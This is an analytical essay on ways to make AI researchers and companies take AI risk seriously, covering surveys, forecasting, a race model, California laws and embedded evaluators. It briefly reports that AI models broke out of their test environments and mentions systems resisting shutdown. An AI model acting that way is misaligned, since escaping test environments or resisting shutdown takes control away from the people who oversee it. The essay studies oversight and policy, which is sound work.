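The best evidence that AI researchers can hold a strong norm is their opposition to work on lethal autonomous weapons. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung et al., 2021) reports a survey of 524 researchers, 17% of those contacted, conducted in September and October 2019. Fifty-eight percent strongly opposed other researchers working on these weapons. If their own organisation decided to do such work, 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign, and 25% said they would speak out publicly.

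The question combined resigning with threatening to resign, which risks much less, and few respondents had ever faced the choice. But the objection was specific, which makes it more credible. Only 20% strongly opposed work on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. Respondents who only wanted to sound ethical would probably have condemned all three. A single survey can't show how this norm arose, so it gives little guidance on how to create another, such as a norm against building systems that improve themselves.

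In the same survey, 68% of respondents wanted the field to give AI safety higher priority, compared with 47% in a similar survey in 2016. Zhang and colleagues warn that a change of definition may be responsible for the increase. The 2016 questionnaire described safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing risks rather than making systems more capable, and its examples included long-term existential risks. The 2019 version described it as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, which even researchers who dismiss the risk of extinction could support. Baum recommends framing safety in ways that appeal to researchers, but this may also win wider support only for a milder idea of safety.

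Trust also matters in choosing who should deliver a message. Researchers rated their trust in scientific associations to shape AI in the public interest above 2 on a scale from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal). Researchers working in the United States rated the US military 0.73, half the rating the American public gave it. Some researchers might therefore heed a warning about AI from a scientific association but ignore the same warning from the military, though the survey measured trust to shape AI rather than to give warnings.

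### Conference rules, grants and training

Conferences have power over researchers because careers depend on publishing. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the two conferences that Zhang and colleagues sampled, began requiring authors to submit a statement of their work's impact on society. It also sent some papers to ethics advisers and rejected four on ethical grounds.

Baum's theory predicts that such rules will work better where researchers already agree with them. In the 2019 survey, 59% agreed that research institutions should review possible harms before publication, although only 20% agreed strongly, and the agree-or-disagree format may have inflated both figures. Researchers more familiar with AI safety were more likely to support review. Most respondents also did not think that authors must always share everything. While 84% said authors must always share a general description of their methods,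 only 22% said the same of the trained model.

None of this shows that the rules changed anyone's attitude. An author who has to write about possible harms may think about them for the first time, or may copy a paragraph from a colleague's paper. The four rejections are equally hard to interpret, because there would be none if the rule deterred everybody from submitting dangerous work or if reviewers ignored it. A conference could find out more by requiring the statement from a random half of authors and surveying everyone a year later, including on whether they resented the requirement. That would also test Baum's warning about backlash, for which there is still little direct evidence among AI researchers.

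Grants may change what people work on without changing what they believe. Once funding for safety is available, a researcher who studies whether image classifiers work in bad lighting can call her work safety research, which would be accurate under the 2019 definition. A funder that counts papers with "safety" in the title could then report great success even though the same people are doing the same work.

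But money may matter for people who are already interested. Thirteen of the researchers Gates spoke to were open to working on alignment, and almost all of them said they would need more knowledge, a specific research question or some incentive. Months later, 11 of the 13 answered a question about whether they had taken any new actions, and none had. This is consistent with interest fading when nobody offers a project or a salary. But at the overall rate of 15%, we would expect only one or two of the 11 to have acted, so the zero could easily be chance.

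Courses and fellowships could supply both, but their results are easy to misread because the people who apply already care about AI safety. Suppose 60% of a fellowship's graduates work on AI safety three years later, but so do 45% of the applicants who narrowly missed a place. The fellowship's effect would then be about 15 percentage points, or less if the selectors were good at spotting commitment. A programme with more suitable applicants than places could remove this bias by choosing at random among the borderline applicants and comparing those accepted with those rejected.

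All these measures also depend on where researchers work. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) tracked 42,000 AI researchers over two decades and describe universities struggling to keep them as industry attracts more of them. Conditions on university grants don't bind researchers who have left for companies, and conferences can't review papers that those companies don't let them submit.

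### Persuasion, progress or new people

AI researchers appear more worried than they were before 2023, but the surveys described earlier asked different people different questions, so the size of the change is hard to measure. Any shift may have happened because arguments persuaded researchers, because progress and incidents alarmed them, or because different people joined the field.

The third possibility, that the field's membership changes, is easy to overlook. For example, a field might have 1,000 researchers, 40% of whom are worried about AI. If another 1,000 join over three years and 60% of them are worried, the worried share of the field rises to 50% without anyone changing their mind. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) makes the same point about forecasts of when AI will match humans, and follows individual forecasters for that reason.

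Surveying the same people twice rules out new arrivals as the cause of a change in average opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. But the question was about the size of AI's impact, not whether it would be good or bad, and 58% of the experts and 70% of the superforecasters expected the effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive.

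The timing suggests that progress did more than argument. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, the forecasters it follows tended to expect human-level AI sooner in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and sooner again in early 2026. The theoretical case for AI risk hardly weakened in 2025 and recovered in 2026, whereas impressions of new models could well have changed that fast. People with low expectations also had a lot to be surprised by. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI performing at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so. These figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

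AI progress explains beliefs about AI's power better than it explains beliefs about its danger. The sceptics in the 2023 exercise already expected AI to surpass humans at most work this century, but still put the risk of catastrophe near 0.1%. Rosenberg and colleagues found that neither the economic effects of AI nor most measures of its abilities made good cruxes. The sceptics said a real demonstration of dangerous behaviour would shift their views. Some of the researchers who told Gates in 2022 that they weren't interested in alignment also wanted to see the problem in existing systems first.

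By the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of their test environments. If demonstrations matter as much as the 11 sceptics said, their estimates should have risen since. The institute could ask them again, which would test this better than any new survey. It should also ask the worried group again, because their estimates fell in 2023 when governments began to respond.

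Observed progress is the best-supported cause so far of changed expectations about AI, but argument may also have helped. A researcher who heard in 2022 why a system might resist shutdown, and dismissed the argument, would recognise the behaviour when she read about it in 2026. Someone who had never heard the argument might see only a software bug. How much newcomers contributed to the change is largely unmeasured.

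### Should the aim be more concern?

So far, success has meant making researchers more worried. A sceptic can reasonably object that a method should be judged by whether it makes beliefs more accurate, whichever way they move. If the chance of catastrophe is really 0.1%, a course that lowers its students' estimates from 20% to 0.1% has succeeded. One that raises them from 0.1% to 20% has left the students much worse informed, and some will give up useful work to prevent something that was never likely.

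Some of Baum's intrinsic measures do badly on that test. Social norms, respected messengers and stigma can spread a false belief as effectively as a true one. Stigma is the most dangerous, because a researcher who has found a flaw in the case for AI risk may keep it to herself if colleagues would think her reckless. A researcher who has found evidence for the risk may also keep quiet if colleagues laugh at people who mention extinction.

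The Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 questions from its 2022 tournament that had been settled by 2025 and found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their views on long-term risk. Neither side can therefore claim that the better forecasters agree with it. Experts predicted AI progress better than superforecasters did. They gave four results that came true an average probability of 24.6%, while superforecasters gave them 9.7%. But the two groups were about equally accurate over all subjects, and neither was more accurate than a simple rule that nothing would change. Accuracy on short-term questions may not mean accuracy about 2100.

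Advocates of AI safety can answer that they also want people to have accurate beliefs, and that people who did would be worried. This is fair if the advocates would accept a result that went against them. A course could show that openness by teaching the best objections and publishing students' estimates of the risk from before and after the course, even if the estimates fall. It could also check whether students can state the opposing case in terms its supporters accept, as participants in the 2023 exercise had to.

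Advocates can also argue that false reassurance is a worse mistake than a false alarm, because it could kill everyone, while a false alarm wastes money and careers. That is a good reason to take precautions against an unlikely disaster, but not to believe the disaster is likely. Several of the sceptics wanted precautions even at a 1% chance of disaster.

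## Ways to change companies' conduct

Even if a campaigner persuaded the head of an AI company that AI might kill everyone, the company might carry on as before for fear of losing its market to a rival.

### A race that neither company wants

Two hypothetical AI companies, Alder and Birch, can each race or slow down. As in the earlier example about competition, the chance of catastrophe is 10% if both race, 9% if only one does, and 2% if both slow down. Each company earns 20 points of profit if they move at the same speed. If only one races, it earns 30 and the other earns 5. Each chief executive counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100 points, so a 10% chance of one counts as a loss of 10 points.

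| | Birch slows down | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| Alder slows down | Both get 18 | Alder gets −4, Birch gets 21 |
| Alder races | Alder gets 21, Birch gets −4 | Both get 10 |

Both companies would rather slow down together (18 each) than race together (10 each). But if Birch slows down, Alder gets 21 by racing and 18 by slowing down. If Birch races, Alder gets 10 by racing and −4 by slowing down. Alder does better by racing in either case, and so does Birch, so they both race and get 10 each.

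Suppose a campaign convinces both executives that all the risks are twice as high. Slowing down together is then worth 16, and racing while the other company slows down is worth 12, so each company would slow down if it were sure the other would. But if Birch races, Alder still gets 0 by racing and −13 by slowing down. The campaign has made an agreement easier to keep, but neither company has a reason to slow down first.

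Alder would have no reason to slow down alone, however high it estimated the risk to be. Slowing down alone would reduce the risk by a tenth, which would be worth only 10 points even if catastrophe were otherwise certain, and Alder would lose 15 points of profit. An executive who counted a catastrophe as a loss of more than 1,500 points would slow down alone at the original risks, but her shareholders might replace her.

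The numbers are invented, but many people in the industry describe their situation this way. *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 staff letter now with 1,171 signatures, says each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI.

A law that forbids racing takes the choice away from both companies, while a penalty makes racing less profitable. At the original risks, a company gains 3 points by racing if its rival slows down and 14 if its rival races, so a penalty above 14 points makes slowing down the better choice whatever its rival does. If regulators catch only half of violations, the penalty has to be above 28 points.

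The companies could also agree to slow down and check on each other. Suppose the agreement lasts ten quarters, and each company will start racing again if it catches the other cheating. Alder earns 180 points by keeping the agreement. If it cheats and Birch notices after one quarter, Alder gets 21 points in that quarter and 10 in each of the other nine, for a total of 111. Alder gains more by cheating only if it stays hidden for at least eight quarters. This calculation fails if one quarter's head start is enough to win permanently, as it might be with AI that improves itself.

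### Laws on safety plans and incidents

A disclosure law requires companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, so that outsiders can compare what they promised with what they did. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws for frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has required makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine these companies in August 2026.

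There is little evidence so far that SB 53 has made companies more careful. The main American frontier companies had voluntarily published safety plans before it took effect, so the plans themselves don't show much about the law's effect. The law now makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own published plan. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is far too little to deter a company with billions of dollars at stake.

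The main objection is that companies write the plans themselves. A company that worries about breaking its promises can make weaker ones, as several did before any regulator had fined them. Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that no current law requires a frontier model to meet a safety standard before release.

In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California agencies to develop recommendations on compulsory independent checks, auditors inside companies and emergency shutdown. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the next steps on 18 November. On 7 December, legislators introduced SB 27, which Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026) describes as a bill to slow AI progress directly. It would limit the share of computing power that companies use for AI research, set minimum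 spending on safety, and make companies wait before using new models to do AI research. Mowshowitz endorses the bill but says that a year earlier he would have feared a badly implemented version.

In the example, SB 27 would bind both Alder and Birch, while SB 53 mostly lets the public see how fast they are racing. But new California laws usually take effect the following January, so a bill passed in 2027 would normally apply from 2028. The US Department of Justice also has a task force that challenges state AI laws. Ziosi (*Trust but Verify*, 2026) expects how California implements SB 53 to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

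### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, which gives it a reason to prevent even harms that no regulator has thought of. After parents sued Character.AI over harm to their children, including a teenager's suicide, the company announced in October 2025 that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Regulators and senators were also pressing the company, so the lawsuits may not have been the only cause.

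Liability is harder to use against catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company expects to pay only $5 billion, because it would be bankrupt after paying the first $500 billion. If the catastrophe killed everyone, the company would pay nothing.

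Insurance could help with smaller disasters. An insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to inspect its customers and charge careless ones more. But insurers can refuse to cover a risk they don't understand, and in late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. A law could require frontier companies to carry insurance, but insurers have little data for pricing coverage of a catastrophe that has never happened.

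California legislators removed liability provisions from SB 53 before passing it (Winshell, 2025, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*). A separate state law, SB 813, creates a voluntary system of approved auditors. If someone sues an audited company, the audit is relevant to the company's liability but does not settle it. The law therefore rewards companies for accepting an audit but does not give them immunity. The state has until May 2027 to publish the criteria for auditors.

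### Buyers and shareholders

A government that buys AI can impose safety conditions through its contracts faster than a legislature could pass them into law. But it may also use those contracts to demand fewer safeguards. Early in 2026, the US Department of Defense demanded that Anthropic allow any lawful use of its models. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. OpenAI soon reached its own agreement with the department. This is good evidence that procurement can put great pressure on a company, and that a rival can profit when one company refuses the government's terms.

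Private customers can press a company to change by threatening to leave. In August 2023 Zoom changed its terms after customers objected that it might train AI on their calls without consent. These customers could see the problem and had other services to choose from. But they were protecting their own privacy, whereas someone who uses a chatbot at work gains almost nothing personally by switching to a company less likely to cause a catastrophe.

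Shareholders can propose resolutions that ask a company to disclose or change something. In 2024 a resolution asking Apple to report on its use of AI failed, but it won about 37% of the vote despite management's opposition. At Alphabet and Meta, the founders hold shares with extra votes, so they can defeat a resolution even if most other shareholders support it.

Investors may also want faster progress. ABC News describes Anthropic and OpenAI as racing towards potentially record-breaking share offerings, although OpenAI said in September that it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. The delay would cost OpenAI money if investors became less enthusiastic, but the company could also have had commercial reasons for waiting.

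### Evaluators inside the companies

A company will keep an agreement with a rival only if it can tell whether the rival is cheating, and a regulator needs the same information to enforce a rule. For most of AI's history, outside evaluators could not have supplied that. They typically tested a finished model shortly before release, often under terms that the company set. The nonprofit evaluator METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published about its June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026).

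Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can also do damage inside the company long before release. Apollo Research therefore wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. It is an evaluator itself and would get work from this arrangement.

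Anthropic had promised such access in September. On 15 October, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had begun to receive it. Six METR employees got company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can remove non-public information from them (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

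That power mattered in the first assessment, which METR published three weeks later. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

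Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. This is a fair reason, since publishing that information would make the race worse. But readers can't check whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusion, or whether Anthropic removed only what it needed to. METR was free to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, so readers can at least tell how much they are taking on trust.

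METR has given readers some reason to trust it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low. But it also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold, which was an inconvenient conclusion to publish before a share offering.

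METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and computing credits, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Its dependence on access may matter more than money, since METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect whether companies give it access again. One member of its team had also received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the work.

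Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this. The missing check leaves the most serious gap for anyone hoping to verify a slowdown, because Birch would need roughly that information to know whether Alder was keeping its word.

### What OpenAI agreed to

Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and Goodfire will study the internal workings of models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out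 the terms for the other two, and the table compares those terms with METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 11 weeks for the first assessment | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Employee-like | Limited to four agreed questions | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| Company's power over the text | Can redact non-public information | Can request redactions of confidential information | Can request redactions of non-public information |
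| Can the evaluator disclose the effect of redactions? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other limits on publication | – | Needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof to use what employees say | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It cannot publish results about internal-only models, which removes much of the benefit of inside access, since nobody else can test those models. However, the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report, and Transluce can publish a list of the access requests that OpenAI refused.

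Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, criticised the assessors' limited access in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This rule would probably make employees hesitate to share information that could embarrass the company. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

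Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI's programme plainly falls short of Altman's promise, but he welcomes it because it is voluntary. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work, since its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Both views seem right. Evaluators could publish more in November than in June, and Anthropic's example probably helped. But a company that volunteers access can also narrow it, as OpenAI did within ten weeks. California legislators have proposed a bill that would place independent auditors inside frontier companies, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). A legal right of entry would make evaluators less dependent on the companies' goodwill. They would still need to know what to look for, and someone would need the power to act on what they found.

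### Letters, pledges and whistleblowers

Staff can put pressure on a company because it needs them. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, and some resigned. In response, Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, but it dropped that rule in 2025.

In the Google letter, employees asked their own company to give up one contract. *Pacing the Frontier* made its request to the US government instead, which is why executives could sign it. It hasn't yet required any of their companies to do anything differently.

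Under a 2026 proposal, researchers would pledge to stop work together, each on the condition that enough others made the same pledge. Suppose the pledge takes effect once 500 researchers at Alder and 500 at Birch have signed. The first person to sign risks little, because no one has to stop until the other 999 have signed, and neither company loses its researchers while its rival keeps working. The pledge therefore deals with the problem of going first better than an ordinary strike or resignation does.

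Once the pledge took effect, signatories would have to give up their pay, and perhaps valuable shares, while trusting the others to do the same. If only the most worried people signed, the companies would keep their least worried researchers. Staff also lose bargaining power as AI takes over their work, so a pledge organised in 2028 might achieve less than the same pledge in 2026.

Whistleblowers can change conduct by revealing what a company wants to hide. In May 2024, journalists reported that OpenAI had told departing employees they could lose their vested shares unless they signed agreements not to criticise it. Within days OpenAI said it would not take the shares, and it then released former employees from the agreements. The effect was unusually clear, but the change was a small concession compared with delaying a model.

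SB 53 protects some whistleblowers from retaliation, but late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The law covers employees whose work involves assessing or managing critical safety risks, so an engineer on another team who comes across a hidden test result may have to rely on other laws. It protects reports to managers and the authorities, but not social media posts like Coxon's.

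Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI fired in October 2026, say in their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the line between permitted and forbidden conduct has become unclear. They deny leaking to the press and say they worked with outside organisations within the company's norms. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The letter gives one side of a dispute, and OpenAI may have had good reasons to dismiss them. But colleagues who don't know those reasons may avoid talking to evaluators, who would then learn less even if they had generous access.

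### Public condemnation

Public condemnation threatens a company's reputation, which it needs to attract staff, customers and political allies. In November 2026 the Future of Life Institute publicised a statement calling on people to curb Anthropic's political influence and reject its "reckless bid for technological dominance". The signatories included Nobel laureates, the psychologist Steven Pinker, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin and Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf.

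It is too early to know whether the statement will change anything. Anthropic presents itself as the responsible AI company and was preparing to sell shares, so it had more reputation to lose than most of its rivals. But some signatories have ties to its competitors, which makes their criticism easier to dismiss. The statement also combines two complaints, that Anthropic is dangerous and that it is too powerful. Someone who thinks extinction is far-fetched could sign because of the second, so the number of signatures doesn't show how many signatories fear self-improving AI.

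Condemnation could also make companies more secretive. The institute used Anthropic's own share prospectus and METR's assessment as evidence against the company. It claimed that Anthropic had nearly doubled the speed of AI development, which went beyond METR's estimate. That estimate was about Anthropic's own models and did not attribute all of the acceleration to AI. A rival might conclude from this that it should keep evaluators out. Campaigners can weaken that incentive by criticising companies at least as harshly for refusing access as for what evaluators find.

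### The industry's case against strong rules

Executives who oppose strong rules argue that delaying AI would lead to deaths. If faster AI would save a million people a year through better medicine, a six-month delay would mean 500,000 more deaths. With eight billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.006 percentage points. Even someone who puts the total risk at 0.1% could support the delay if it removed at least a sixteenth of that risk. But a delay might not lower the risk at all, because it helps only if people use the time to make AI safer. This is a reason to combine a slowdown with spending on safety, as SB 27 would.

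Another argument against rules is that they would help China win. In the example, a Chinese company would be a third player that American law does not bind. If it were a year behind, Alder and Birch could slow down for several months and keep their lead, but if it were a month behind, they could not. Amodei proposes a treaty, which he compares to Cold War limits on missiles that reduced the possible destruction but left each country its deterrent. But governments could count missile silos from satellites, and it would be harder to see what a data centre is computing, so inspection is as important between countries as it is between companies.

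Critics also suspect that leading companies want rules to keep competitors out. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) reports that some academics and practitioners believed leaders who were losing ground had used the July letter to try to change the rules. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that spreading fear of doom and centralising regulation was the greater danger, although Meta's chief scientist had signed the letter.

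Lawmakers can make safety rules less likely to protect leading developers from competition by exempting small companies. SB 53 applies its heaviest duties only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a start-up doesn't need a compliance department to compete. Requiring every developer to get a licence would protect the leaders much more. But the exemption works only while dangerous models are expensive to build. If a small company could train one cheaply, lawmakers would have to choose between burdening small firms and leaving a dangerous model outside the rules.
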